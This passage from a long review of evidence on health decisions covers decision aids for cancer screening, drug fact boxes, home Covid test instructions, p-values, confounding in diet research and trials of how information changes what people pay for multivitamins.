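| Knowledge | 107 | 11.9 points higher on a 100-point scale | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 1.94 times as many people | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 21 | 1.75 times as many people | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | 22 | No clear difference | High |

In trials that use a measure like Marteau's, the share of informed choices can rise a great deal just because more people pass the knowledge test, as in Australia. The third row therefore doesn't necessarily show that decision aids lead to better decisions. The lack of a difference in regret suggests that reading about harms doesn't usually leave people unhappy with what they chose.

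The review treats the choice itself as a secondary outcome. This is sensible because the trials covered 71 different decisions, and good information need not push people in the same direction on heart drugs, knee replacements and prostate tests. The effects also vary within screening. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, which combines the results of earlier reviews, reports an odds ratio of 0.87 for attendance after a decision aid, with a margin of error from 0.67 to 1.13. If 60% of people would otherwise attend, about 57% would attend with the aid, though the true figure could be from 50% to 63%.

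Decision aids can also raise attendance when few people go for screening. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* reports that in one American trial of lung cancer screening, 37.7% of patients who used a decision aid as part of a doctor's visit had a scan within six months, compared with 21.1% of the others. Other lung screening trials found no difference.

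### Intentions and attendance at breast screening

Hersch, Barratt and colleagues ran the most careful trial of information about overdiagnosis, reported in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection* (2015). They recruited 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 who had not had a mammogram in the past two years. Both groups received a decision aid explaining how many deaths screening prevents and how often it raises false alarms. Only one group's aid also covered overdiagnosis, so that information alone can explain any difference between the groups.

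About three weeks later, 74% of the women who had read about overdiagnosis intended to have screening, compared with 87% of the others. Fewer had a positive attitude to it (69% against 83%), and more made an informed choice (24% against 15%). The difference in informed choice depends heavily on the knowledge test. When Hersch and colleagues required women to understand only the ideas, and not the numbers, 50% made an informed choice, against 19% of the others.

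*Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* reports on the same women after two years of follow-up. By then, 34% of the women who had read about overdiagnosis still understood the main ideas, compared with 20% of the others. But the 13-point difference in intentions had disappeared, and 55.1% of the women who had read about overdiagnosis had taken part in screening, compared with 56.0% of the others.

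The trial was too small to show that attendance was unaffected. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6. A lasting fall of 13 points is unlikely, though, so anyone who judged by the three-week interview alone would have overestimated how many women would stay away. Over two years the women probably received invitations, spoke to doctors and heard from friends, and these influences could have outweighed a few pages of reading.

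An Italian trial had a similar result among women invited to breast screening for the first time. *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* reports that 43.9% of the women who used an interactive website made an informed choice, compared with 36.9% of those who read a standard online brochure. More of the website users knew about overdiagnosis (38% against 25%), but attendance was nearly the same in both groups (84% and 83%). Fewer than half of the 2,119 women who joined the trial completed it, and those who did were probably more interested in screening than most.

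### Women in their forties and over 74

Benefit and harm are more closely balanced for younger women, who have less breast cancer and more false alarms. Scherer, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Mammography Screening Preferences Among Screening-Eligible Women in Their 40s*, surveyed 495 American women aged 39 to 49 before and after reading a decision aid that included an estimate of each woman's own risk. The share who preferred to wait until they were older rose from 27.0% to 38.5%. The share who never wanted a mammogram was 5.4% before and 4.3% after.

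The women who preferred to wait had a lower risk of breast cancer on average, as one would expect if they were using the information well. This difference is better evidence of good use than the overall shift. But the survey had no comparison group, and answering the same question before and after reading about harms may have prompted some women to change their answer. The survey also recorded preferences, which can fade, as the Australian trial showed.

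Harden (2024) notes in *Mammograms in Their 40s?* that the women answered in 2022, when the panel that issues American screening guidelines still told women in their forties to decide individually with their doctors. In 2024 the panel began to recommend a mammogram every two years from the age of 40, so a woman who would rather wait now has to go against its advice.

In a trial with 546 American women over 74, about half received a workbook on mammography before they saw their doctor. Over the next 18 months, the share who had a mammogram was 9.1 percentage points lower in this group than among the other women, according to AuntMinnie's *Decision aid reduces breast overscreening for older women*. The case for screening is weaker at that age because a slow-growing cancer has less time to do harm. The workbook also led more women to discuss screening with their doctor, whose opinion may have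 influenced them as much as the workbook's figures did.

### Fact boxes for medicines

In some decisions, nearly everyone would prefer the same option, so researchers can judge the choice directly. The doctors Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch used this approach in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009). Their fact box was a one-page table comparing people who took a drug with people who took something else.

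In one of the two trials, 231 American adults received real advertisements for two heartburn drugs by post. For half, a fact box replaced the page of small print. One drug was much more effective than the other, and their side effects were similar. With the fact box, 70% recognised that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of those with the small print. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of the fact box group chose the better one, compared with 31% of the small print group.

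The second trial, with 219 people, concerned drugs to prevent heart attacks and strokes. The fact box gave the benefit as an absolute risk. Of the people given the box, 72% correctly stated how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those given the small print. In the small-print group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These effects are large, and the heartburn trial is some of the clearest evidence that a better table can change a choice. But nobody in it had to take a drug, and a real patient would usually need a doctor to agree. The materials came by post, so people could read the box while they answered. They might have been no better at judging a new advertisement a month later without a box.

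### Instructions for home Covid-19 tests

People who take a home test have to interpret the result without a doctor. Early home tests for Covid-19 missed many infections, so someone with symptoms who had recently met an infected person could easily have the virus despite a negative result. In *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results*, Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would take this into account.

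In April 2021, researchers asked American adults online to imagine being Jamie, an unvaccinated 45-year-old who takes a home COVID-19 test. Jamie had symptoms, a recent exposure to the virus, both or neither. Participants read the instructions that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised for the test, a version the researchers had written and tested on users, or no instructions. The analysis covered 338 people. Official advice was to quarantine after a negative result if Jamie had symptoms, a recent exposure or both.

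| After a negative result | Authorised instructions | New instructions | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would wrongly not quarantine (symptoms, contact or both) | 33% | 14% | 24% |
| Would wrongly not quarantine (both) | 36% | 4% | 21% |
| Would quarantine needlessly (neither) | 31% | 22% | 10% |

Fewer people made the dangerous mistake with the new instructions than with the authorised ones, and there was no sign that the new instructions had just made people more cautious about everything. The authorised instructions seemed to do worse than no instructions, though that difference could be due to chance. Each combination of instructions and situation had fewer than 31 people, so the individual percentages are rough.

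The participants also estimated how likely Jamie was to have the virus. When Jamie had both symptoms and a contact, the median estimate after a negative result was 20% with the authorised instructions, 60% without any and 85% with the new ones. Woloshin and colleagues take this as evidence that readers of the new instructions understood the risk best. That is doubtful, because if the test detects 70% of infections and never gives a false alarm, 85% is right only if Jamie's chance of infection was about 95% before the test. An estimate of 60% implies a chance of 83% beforehand, which is at least as believable.

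The new instructions listed what to do in each situation, so people could act correctly even if they could not work out the probability. That may be enough for public health, but the benefit would probably not extend to a home test for another disease.

### Why knowledge can rise while choices stay the same

In some screening trials, people learn a good deal and then do what they would have done anyway. This could have several explanations, which have different implications for teaching.

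Many people may have values that lead them to the same choice even after they learn the new facts. If most women would accept six overdiagnoses to prevent one death, learning that the real number is about three gives them no reason to decline screening. Only those who were already close to declining would change their minds, which fits the lower risk of the American women in their forties who decided to wait. If this explanation is right, the trials are not disappointing, because the purpose of the information is to help people understand what they are choosing.

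Others may leave the decision to someone they trust. AuntMinnie's *Women delay breast screening after learning of pros and cons* quotes Scherer as saying that many women in her survey wanted to follow their doctor's recommendation. Nearly all the Australians who received bowel test kits decided without a doctor, and their participation in screening did change. The two situations differ in many other ways, so a proper test would give everyone the same decision aid and randomly choose who also receives a doctor's recommendation.

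Fear of cancer could also outweigh any statistic. Someone frightened enough may accept hundreds of false alarms for a small chance of avoiding a cancer death, and it is hard to say whether that choice reflects considered values or decades of campaigns. AuntMinnie's *Media messaging affects perceptions of breast cancer screening* describes research in which personal stories tended to make women favour screening, while messages about evidence often made them angry or sceptical. In the Australian bowel trial, attendance fell even though the decision aid didn't change worry about cancer, so fear can't have determined everyone's decision.

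Some people read the information and don't believe it. According to a research grant summary on the website Grantome, many women express disbelief when they first hear of overdiagnosis, and advice to match screening to each woman's risk can make them suspect rationing. Steckelberg and colleagues suggest that Germans who strongly favoured screening may have rejected figures that conflicted with their view. A longer explanation of the numbers would do little to help these readers, who might need to know where the numbers came from and why earlier campaigns left them out.

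People may also remember only a gist, such as "screening finds cancer early and early is better", which the numbers don't affect. The low scores for numerical knowledge in several trials support this. But in the Australian bowel trial, the two groups behaved differently even though they understood the basic ideas equally well and differed only in their knowledge of the numbers. Researchers could test the explanation by giving people different figures and checking whether their choices change. Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, describes an experiment of roughly this kind, in which some older women saw a decision aid that showed a low risk of overdiagnosis and then rated how likely they were to have a mammogram.

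Another explanation is that the trials often couldn't have detected a change. Many recruited people who already favoured screening, and some counted plans as behaviour. The heartburn and Covid-19 trials found much larger effects on choices, but those choices were hypothetical and people had no long-standing habit to give up. It is therefore unclear whether screening decisions are unusually hard to change or hypothetical ones are unusually easy to change.

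### Facts for one choice or a skill for many

Nearly all of these trials tested materials that supply the facts for a single choice. They are good evidence that people can use clear information, but they don't test whether teaching people to reason about probability or causes improves their decisions. The risk primer was designed to teach a general skill, but its trials tested only knowledge, not decisions.

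The German bowel-screening trial nearly combined the two. Its brochure directed people to optional online lessons on risk and on diagnostic tests, which could have helped them with other decisions. The researchers did not record who used the lessons, so nobody knows whether the lessons had any effect. They could have tested this by inviting a random half of the brochure group to take the lessons and later asking everyone about a different screening test.

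Few trials have counted the tests and treatments that doctors order after a course in probability. Training studies usually measure only the accuracy of the estimates, as Kim and colleagues did with their medical students. One exception is *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (1995), in which Roy Poses, Randall Cebul and Robert Wigton taught doctors to judge how likely patients with sore throats were to have a streptococcal infection, the kind that antibiotics treat. The doctors' estimates became more accurate, but their use of antibiotics did not fall.

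The result supports the suspicion that doctors sometimes make high estimates to justify a treatment they already intend to give. It concerns one illness and a small group of doctors, and patients who expected a prescription may have influenced those doctors more than any probability did. Doctors might respond differently when deciding on a costly scan or a risky biopsy.

More recent efforts to reduce unnecessary tests mostly try to change doctors' habits and surroundings. *Low-value medical orders* describes computer prompts that ask for a reason when a doctor orders a doubtful test, and reports that compare a doctor's orders with those of colleagues. It also recommends education, especially for trainees. *Effect of a Peer Comparison and Educational Intervention* combined education with such comparisons in 14 primary care practices in Massachusetts, and recruited the doctors who ordered the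 most routine tests of little value. Its main outcome was the quality of their conversations with patients about tests. If orders fall after a combined program like this, the comparison with colleagues may be the cause, so a trial would need a group of doctors who received only the lessons to show that the teaching worked.

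## Why dietary research invites both errors

A woman considering a mammogram can look up how often screening helps and how often it harms. Someone deciding whether to give up bacon or take vitamin E usually has less to go on, often just a news report about a study that recorded what people ate and tracked who fell ill. Readers can easily mistake the resulting correlation for causation. They can also misjudge how likely the finding is to be true, because researchers rule out luck with the p-value, a conditional probability that people often transpose.

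### What a p-value measures

Suppose a study finds that people who eat walnuts live longer than people who don't, with a p-value of 0.03. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if walnuts have no effect:

p-value = P(data at least this extreme | no effect)

Many people read it as P(no effect | data) and conclude that there is only a 3% chance that walnuts do nothing. The study alone can't establish that probability, just as a mammogram's false-positive rate alone can't establish how likely a woman with a positive result is to be healthy. Both probabilities also depend on a base rate.

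Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation assumes many things besides the absence of an effect, such as that nobody picked out this result because its p-value was small. In the walnut study, it assumes that walnut eaters are otherwise like everyone else. A small p-value suggests that one of these assumptions may be false, but it doesn't show which one, so walnuts may lengthen life or walnut eaters may just be richer.

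Even people with scientific training get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a 1995 survey that asked 53 psychology students in Israel what a significant result means. The options were that it proves an effect, disproves "no effect", makes an effect probable, makes "no effect" improbable, or none of these. Only 13% correctly chose "none of these". Some of the other students may have meant only that the result is evidence against "no effect", which is reasonable. But in a later survey of 247 Australian general practitioners, only 29% correctly interpreted a p-value of 0.05.

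The review left out studies of laypeople. Laypeople rarely see a p-value, but they do see the word "significant" and may take it to mean "important". About a third of 707 American pharmacists and pharmacy students thought that a statistically significant result was sure to matter to patients.

### The predictive value of a research finding

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) treated research as a kind of screening test. The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Sensitivity is the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The false-positive rate is the 5% significance threshold, and the positive predictive value is the share of significant findings that are true.

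In a hypothetical example, researchers test 1,000 hypotheses of the form "this food affects that disease", of which 50 are true. Their studies have a power of 50%, so they detect 25 of the true hypotheses. They also produce false positives for 5% of the other 950, or about 48.

| | True hypotheses with a significant result | False hypotheses with a significant result | Share of significant results that are true |
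|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 true | 25 | 48 | 34% |
| 500 of 1,000 true | 250 | 25 | 91% |
| 50 true, with confounding | 25 | 190 | 12% |
| 50 true, with confounding and very large studies | 50 | 190 | 21% |

The p-value threshold is the same in every row. Anyone who reads it as the chance that a finding is false would expect 95% of the findings to be true, but in the first row only about a third are. The share is much higher in the second row because half of the hypotheses were true to begin with.

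In the third row, confounding makes 20% of the false hypotheses look true, instead of the 5% that chance alone would produce. Larger studies help when there is no confounding. If the studies in the first row were large enough to detect every real effect, the share of true findings would rise from 34% to 51%. With this confounding, the share can't rise above 21%, because a larger study measures the same unfair comparison more precisely. Greenland and colleagues note that in a large study, small flaws can be enough to produce a significant result. If larger studies made 40% of the false hypotheses look true, the share of true findings would fall back to 12%.

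Repeating a study is another remedy, because a finding is more likely to be true if other studies confirm it (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007, *Most Published Research Findings Are False*). If two independent studies tested each hypothesis in the first row and chance were the only source of error, about 84% of the findings that were significant in both would be true. But the second study will probably repeat the first one's mistake if its walnut eaters are also richer.

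Ioannidis estimated that a finding from a good randomised trial has about an 85% chance of being true if the treatment had an even chance of working before the trial. But he put the chance at only about 20% for a finding from a large exploratory population study that tests ten false hypotheses for every true one.

These figures are only as good as the assumptions behind them. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they call the argument partly circular. Ioannidis's model, they say, allows so much for bias that no study could ever provide more than modest evidence, so a gloomy result was bound to follow. Ioannidis (2007), in his reply to them, denies ruling out convincing evidence and gives a formula for the ceiling that bias imposes:

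highest possible predictive value = R ÷ (R + u)

R is the number of true hypotheses for each false one, and u is the share of false hypotheses that bias turns into findings. With the invented numbers, R is 50 ÷ 950 and u is 0.2, which gives the 21% in the table. The formula is sound, but nobody knows the right values of R and u for nutrition. A screening programme can count cancers, but no one has a list of the foods that cause disease. The model also treats every hypothesis as simply true or false, although a food might have a real effect too small to matter.

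### Measuring what people eat

Much of the evidence on diet comes from cohort studies, which follow people for years and compare those who eat more of something with those who eat less. Most large cohorts use a food frequency questionnaire, which asks how often people usually eat various foods. According to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, food diaries and interviews about the previous day's meals track true intake better, but they cost more.

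All these methods rely on people's memory and honesty. Researchers can check them against the energy people burn, because people whose weight is steady must eat roughly that much. Scientists measure the energy burned by having people drink water that contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. In *Predictive equation derived from 6,497 doubly labelled water measurements*, Bajunaid, Niu and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to predict energy use from weight, age, sex and a few other facts. They then compared the predictions with what 18,567 people in British and American surveys reported eating.

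They put the level of misreporting at 27.4%. The first published version said more than 50%, but an *Author Correction* (2025) traced this to a mix-up of units. The corrected figure includes people who accurately described an unusual day, so it doesn't mean that more than a quarter of people lied or forgot. The reported balance of nutrients shifted as misreporting increased, so the errors weren't random and can create false links between particular nutrients and body weight. Bajunaid and colleagues also recall that scientists thought for decades that people with obesity ate very little and must burn unusually little energy. Later measurements showed that they didn't burn less.

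Poor measurement can make the effects of food look smaller as well as larger. *Can we use biomarkers in combination with self-reports* explains that in a simple comparison, reporting errors tend to make a real link look weaker. When researchers adjust for several factors at once, the errors can bias the result in either direction. Blood and urine tests can correct some of this, but *Dietary biomarkers* recommends using them to supplement questionnaires, not replace them.

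### Healthy users

Comparisons between people with different diets would be unfair even with perfect records of what they ate, because people who follow advice about food often follow other health advice too. They may smoke less, exercise more and see a doctor sooner. This healthy-user confounding can make a useless product look beneficial.

Suppose 1,000 people take a vitamin that has no effect and another 1,000 don't take it. Of those who take it, 10% smoke, compared with 30% of the others. During the study, 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers die. That makes 110 deaths among the people who take the vitamin and 130 among those who don't, so the vitamin appears to cut the risk of death by 15%.

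Researchers can remove this difference by comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers. In practice, they use a statistical model to adjust for many such differences at once. *Meat consumption and mortality*, a report from a European cohort in which 26,344 people died, shows how much adjustment can change a result. Adjusted only for age, sex and study centre, the death rate among people who ate at least 160 grams of red meat a day was 37% higher than among those who ate 10 to 20 grams. With fuller adjustment, it was 14% higher.

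More than half of the apparent harm therefore came from other differences between the groups. The remaining 14% could be an effect of the meat or of habits that the researchers measured badly or not at all. Adjustment can also remove part of a real effect. If meat shortened lives by making people heavier, adjusting for weight would hide some of the harm. The same study found a stronger link for processed meat, with a death rate 44% higher after adjustment. That link is harder to attribute to other habits, but it does not prove that processed meat caused the deaths.

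### Fifty ingredients from a cookbook

Ioannidis had imagined a field in which researchers link 60 nutrients to a cancer although none of them affects it. The published effects would then measure only the researchers' bias. For *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?* (2013), he and Jonathan Schoenfeld looked at real studies. They picked 50 common ingredients from random recipes in a cookbook and searched for recent research on each one and cancer.

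They found studies of 40 of the ingredients. Of 264 individual results, the original researchers concluded from 103 that the food raised the risk of cancer and from 88 that it lowered the risk, together 72% of the total. Yet three quarters of the estimates had weak statistical support or none. The claimed effects were also large. In studies that reported harm, the typical risk was 2.2 times as high among people who ate more of the food, and in studies that reported a benefit it was about half as high.

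Schoenfeld and Ioannidis then looked at 36 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Only 13 reported a higher or lower risk. The typical estimate was a 4% lower risk, which is close to no effect, and half of the estimates lay between a 15% reduction and a 10% increase. Some foods could still cause cancer and others prevent it, but the real effects are probably much smaller than the individual studies suggested.

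Researchers were also more likely to include a result in their article's summary if it was statistically significant. Most journalists and many doctors read only the summary, so this selection affects what the public hears even before a press officer or journalist exaggerates anything.

### A thousand ways to analyse red meat

Researchers have to decide whom to include in a study, which statistical model to use and what to adjust for. Dena Zeraatkar and her colleagues at McMaster University in Canada tested how much these decisions affect the link between unprocessed red meat and early death. The cardiologist John Mandrola describes their study in a commentary for The Hospitalist.

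The team found 70 different methods of analysis in 15 published studies of red meat and death. The choices in those methods could be combined in about 10 quadrillion ways, so the team tried a sample of about 1,200 on data from one American health survey. The estimates ranged from a 49% lower risk of death among people who ate more red meat to a 75% higher risk, with a median of 6% lower. Only 48 of the analyses gave a statistically significant result, and 40 of those linked red meat to a lower risk.

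About 4% of the results were significant, roughly what chance would produce if red meat made no difference. That comparison is only a rough guide because all the analyses used the same people, so their errors tended to be correlated. To decide what to adjust for, the team also chose sets of factors at random from those in earlier studies. An expert would choose them more carefully, and an analysis that leaves out an important confounder deserves less weight than one that includes it. The study is good evidence that a researcher could get almost any answer from these data, but weaker evidence that red meat is harmless.

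*Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat* combined the evidence on six health outcomes and estimated that the risk was lowest for people who ate none. But the uncertainty range for the safest amount was 0 to 200 grams a day, from no red meat to a large steak every day.

*Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery* tried 10,000 models on each of several other questions. Higher vitamin D levels were associated with more Covid-19 infections in 55% of the models and fewer in the other 45%. More worryingly, people who took lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, had higher blood pressure in 46% of the models. This is reverse causation, because doctors prescribe the drug to people whose blood pressure is high. Anyone who trusted those models would conclude that an effective medicine does harm. Similarly, people may change their diet because they already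 feel unwell.

### Vitamins that failed in trials

A randomised trial can check what a cohort study suggests. The best-known example of a trial contradicting cohort studies involves beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. People in cohort studies who ate more of it had less lung cancer, so researchers in Finland gave it as a pill to a random half of about 29,000 male smokers. In 1994 they reported that the men given beta-carotene had developed 18% more lung cancer than the others.

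The same thing happened with vitamin E. In 1993 two large American cohort studies linked vitamin E supplements to less heart disease, but a trial of more than 9,000 people at high risk, published in 2000, found no benefit. Cohort studies still link vitamin E to better health. *Independent and combined associations of dietary antioxidant exposure* (2026) reports that Americans with higher intakes of vitamin E were less likely to die during the study, though the researchers say the cause is uncertain.

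Such failures are famous partly because they were surprising, so they can't show how often cohort studies mislead. A fairer test collects every question that both cohort studies and randomised trials have examined. A research group in Freiburg, Germany, has done this three times. *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomised controlled trials* (Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2021) was the first. *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues, 2024) used only reviews that covered both kinds of study. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues, 2025) matched single trials with single cohorts.

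All three divide the risk ratio from the trials by the risk ratio from the cohorts, so a result of 1 means perfect agreement. If a cohort finds that people who take a supplement have 0.80 times the usual risk, and a trial finds 0.88 times, the result is 1.10. The table gives the average result for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as cancer, and the range in which a new comparison would probably fall.

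| | Pairs in the whole study | Average ratio | Likely range for a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2021 | 97 | 1.09 | 0.81–1.46 |
| Stadelmaier and colleagues, 2024 | 82 | 1.04 | 0.77–1.41 |
| Stadelmaier and colleagues, 2025 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.64–1.56 |

The two kinds of study agree well on average, but large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and a reader usually wants to know about one food. If a cohort study finds a 20% lower risk, the range in the last row means that a matching trial might find anything from a 49% lower risk to a 25% higher one.

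The average would also be close to 1 if most foods and vitamins had little effect, because both kinds of study would then find little. The pairs in which the cohorts found a benefit are more revealing. The 2024 comparison had 54 of these, with a ratio of 1.10. At that ratio, a 15% reduction in a cohort would become about 6% in a trial. Part of this shrinkage comes from selecting the cohorts with the most favourable results, some of which were due to chance. Readers face the same problem because favourable results are the ones that make the news.

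The number of pairs that agree depends on how agreement is defined. The 2025 comparison counted 53 of 64 pairs as agreeing because the difference between trial and cohort was not statistically significant. This rule is too lenient, since a small trial's margin of error can be wide enough to include very different results. The 2024 comparison required both kinds of study to find a significant effect in the same direction, or both to find no significant effect and none large enough to matter. Only 15 of 79 pairs met this rule, which is probably too strict because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

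Another check is to count how often the trial and the cohort pointed in the same direction. In the 2025 comparison, 32 of the 54 pairs with such outcomes did. But about 70% of the trials and 74% of the cohorts had results in the direction of a benefit, so pairing them at random would also have produced around 32 matches. The good average is therefore little help in judging whether a particular cohort finding will hold up. This doesn't prove that cohorts are uninformative, because many of the effects were close to zero, where the direction is mostly luck.

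### The case for cohort studies

Nutritional epidemiologists, who study diet and disease in populations, reply that many failed trials tested something different from what the cohorts observed. In the beta-carotene trial, long-term smokers took pills, while the cohort studies had mostly recorded what people ate. A pill can contain far more of a substance than any meal, and a beta-carotene pill lacks the other substances in a carrot.

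The comparisons support this argument. In 2024, Stadelmaier and colleagues found that trials and cohort studies disagreed most clearly, with a ratio of 1.20, when the trials tested supplements and the cohort studies measured nutrient levels in people's blood. When both studied what people ate, the ratio was 0.93, which was not clearly different from 1. Schwingshackl and colleagues also found that the two kinds of study gave similar results when they examined the same type of intake.

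Trials and cohorts may also study different people. A vitamin D trial may recruit people who already get enough, so the supplement has no shortage to correct. Cohorts include people with a much wider range of vitamin D levels, so they can detect the harm of having too little.

Time is another problem for trials. In the 2025 comparison, the typical trial lasted about four years and the typical cohort more than seven, with some lasting 30. Cancer can take decades to develop, and researchers could not ethically assign people to eat bacon every day for that long, or expect them to comply. Participants who drift back to their old diet also make the two groups more alike, which hides part of any real effect.

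Trials can also be wrong because they are small. The trial evidence on the Mediterranean diet and breast cancer came from 4,152 women, 35 of whom developed the disease. It suggested a much larger benefit than the cohort studies, which had 35,338 cases among nearly a million women. The women in the trial were older and heavier, which may explain some of the gap, but chance may also explain some of it. The cohort studies could well be closer to the truth in this case.

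Trials and cohort studies also agree on some useful points. In both, people on a Mediterranean diet had less type 2 diabetes, and vitamin C did not prevent prostate cancer. Nutrition research is not obviously worse than the rest of medical research either. Stadelmaier and colleagues cite a similar comparison of trials and cohorts across many medical questions, where the average ratio was also 1.04.

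This is a strong defence of cohort studies as evidence about long-term eating habits. It is less convincing as an explanation for every failed trial, because researchers can nearly always find a difference in dose, age or duration once the results are in. Their case would be stronger if they said in advance which differences matter and predicted what the next trial will find. The 2025 comparison also rated more than half of the cohorts at high or very high risk of bias, mostly because they had not dealt properly with confounding.

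If a trial of beta-carotene pills can't show whether carrots prevent cancer, then a cohort study of carrot eaters can't show that the pills do. Someone deciding whether to buy a supplement should therefore give most weight to trials of that supplement, even if the cohort studies are right about the food.

### What to teach readers of food news

"Correlation is not causation" applies equally to smoking and to walnuts, so it doesn't help a reader judge which link is more likely to be causal. A better lesson would start with the size of the effect. Ioannidis notes that smokers have 3 to 20 times the usual risk of cancer or heart disease, depending on the disease. A difference in exercise or income could hardly produce an effect that large, but it could easily produce the 14% in the red meat study. Pupils could work through the vitamin and smoking example themselves to see how a useless pill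 can look 15% effective.

The lesson could then turn to base rates. Readers can't calculate the probability that a headline is true, but they can learn that a surprising claim from a single study is more likely to be false than if the same result had supported something scientists already had good reason to expect. They should also learn that "significant" means neither "important" nor "95% certain". The table of 1,000 hypotheses would suit pupils who can already work out what a positive mammogram means, since the calculations are the same.

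Readers also need to know what would count as better evidence. A larger study would reduce the role of chance but not of confounding. A second cohort adds most if it comes from a place where people who eat the food have different habits, such as one where walnuts are a cheap staple instead of a health food. If walnut eaters live longer there too, wealth becomes a less likely explanation.

A class could practise on the 2026 vitamin E study. A pupil who has learned only the slogan would dismiss it, but one who has learned more would ask how else people with a high intake differ from other people, notice that the study concerned diet, and look for trials before buying capsules. That pupil might still eat more nuts, which contain vitamin E, because they taste good and the decision doesn't require much certainty.

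## Trials on food and supplement choices

Multivitamins are useful for testing whether better reasoning changes what people buy, because they are cheap and popular, and many trials have found that they don't improve the health of people without a deficiency. MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker (2018), in *Reducing demand for ineffective health remedies*, gave 245 Australian students A$5 each and let them bid for a tube of multivitamins and keep whatever they didn't spend.

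Before bidding, the students read one of six messages and a product description that included common health claims. The table shows how each message changed the average bid, after adjusting for the students' attitudes to supplements. The comparison group bid A$1.99 on average.

| Message | Change in bid | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is insufficient either way (comparison group) | – | – |
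| "Countless people" have benefited | −5 cents | −54 to +44 |
| 3 of 4 users benefited | +45 cents | −3 to +94 |
| 3 of 4 benefited from the vitamins and 3 of 4 from a sugar pill, so the vitamins don't work | −33 cents | −82 to +15 |
| The same, plus the reason: most modern diets already contain enough vitamins | −62 cents | −111 to −13 |
| 3 of 4 benefited from the vitamins and 1 of 4 from a sugar pill, so the vitamins work | +47 cents | −2 to +96 |

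Without the adjustment, students who read the fullest explanation bid 23% less than the comparison group. MacFarlane and colleagues suggest that people may need the reason as well as the figures, since the figures alone had no statistically significant effect. But bids for the two versions differed by only 29 cents, which chance could easily explain with about 41 students in each group.

Both versions also said outright that the vitamins had no benefit, while the comparison group read only that the evidence was insufficient. Students may have bid less because they read that conclusion, without thinking about the sugar pill. A group that read the conclusion without the figures would have shown how much the reasoning contributed.

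Judging by the other bids, many students may have ignored the sugar pill results. Bids rose by 45 cents when students learned only that 3 of 4 users benefited, although that figure alone is no evidence that the vitamins work. Students who also learned that 1 of 4 people benefited from a sugar pill had a good reason to pay more, but their bids rose by only 47 cents.

The auction had a flaw, so the bids may understate what students would really pay. The computer drew a random price, and students who bid at least that much bought the tablets. In the usual version of such an auction, buyers pay the random price, so their best bid is what the product is worth to them. According to the published description, these buyers paid their own bids. A student who valued the tablets at A$4 would then gain nothing by bidding A$4, and would do best on average by bidding A$2. The researchers told students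 to bid honestly and all six groups had the same rule, so the comparison between them is still fair.

### From vitamin tablets to gummy sweets

A few minutes later, the students received another A$2 and could bid on two packets of gummy sweets, one with added multivitamins. The message they had read made no detectable difference to how much extra they offered for the vitamins. Some may have thought sweets with something added were better value anyway, and others may have taken the message to apply only to the tablets.

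The students then read about a fictional nausea drug that had helped 4 out of 5 users. They could rate its effectiveness or say they didn't have enough information, which was the correct answer because there was no comparison group. Students who had just seen the full figures for vitamins and sugar pills were no better at noticing that the comparison group was missing than those who had not. They did rate sugar-pill results as more important for future purchases, so they seem to have learned that such results matter without learning to notice when they are missing.

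### Repeating the experiment

The same team repeated the test in *Countering demand for ineffective health remedies* (MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker, 2020), using the fullest explanation and a separate warning that multivitamins could cause harm. In an online experiment, 179 Americans bid with an imaginary US$5, and the effect of the explanation fell just short of statistical significance. In a laboratory experiment, 198 Australian students bid with a real A$5, and the explanation clearly lowered their bids.

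The researchers had repeated an earlier online run because attitudes to supplements happened to differ between its groups. When they pooled the two runs, the explanation lowered bids by 22%, the warning by 32% and the two together by 50%. The 22% is close to the original 23%, so the effect on immediate bids is probably real, though a replication by another team would be more convincing.

The warning may have worked better than the explanation, but it rested on weaker evidence. MacFarlane and colleagues describe its two sources as randomised trials, but one, by Mursu and colleagues, is a cohort study of older women in Iowa, so illness or other habits could explain the link between supplements and earlier death. The other is a review of trials of antioxidants such as beta-carotene and vitamin E, not ordinary multivitamins. A message can evidently reduce spending without teaching people to tell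 a correlation from a cause.

MacFarlane, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested two corrections of a false claim that high doses of vitamin E cure Covid-19 (*Refuting Spurious COVID-19 Treatment Claims Reduces Demand and Misinformation Sharing*). The 678 American participants bid an imaginary US$5 on a bottle of capsules and said how they would respond to a social media post repeating the claim. One correction was a cautious statement that there was no conclusive evidence. The other identified the tricks in the original article and explained that most people recover from Covid-19 whether or not they take supplements.

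| Participants read | Average bid | Would like or share the false post |
|---|---|---|
| General article on immunity | $2.08 | 50.0% |
| False claim | $2.22 | 59.1% |
| False claim and cautious correction | $1.82 | 41.7% |
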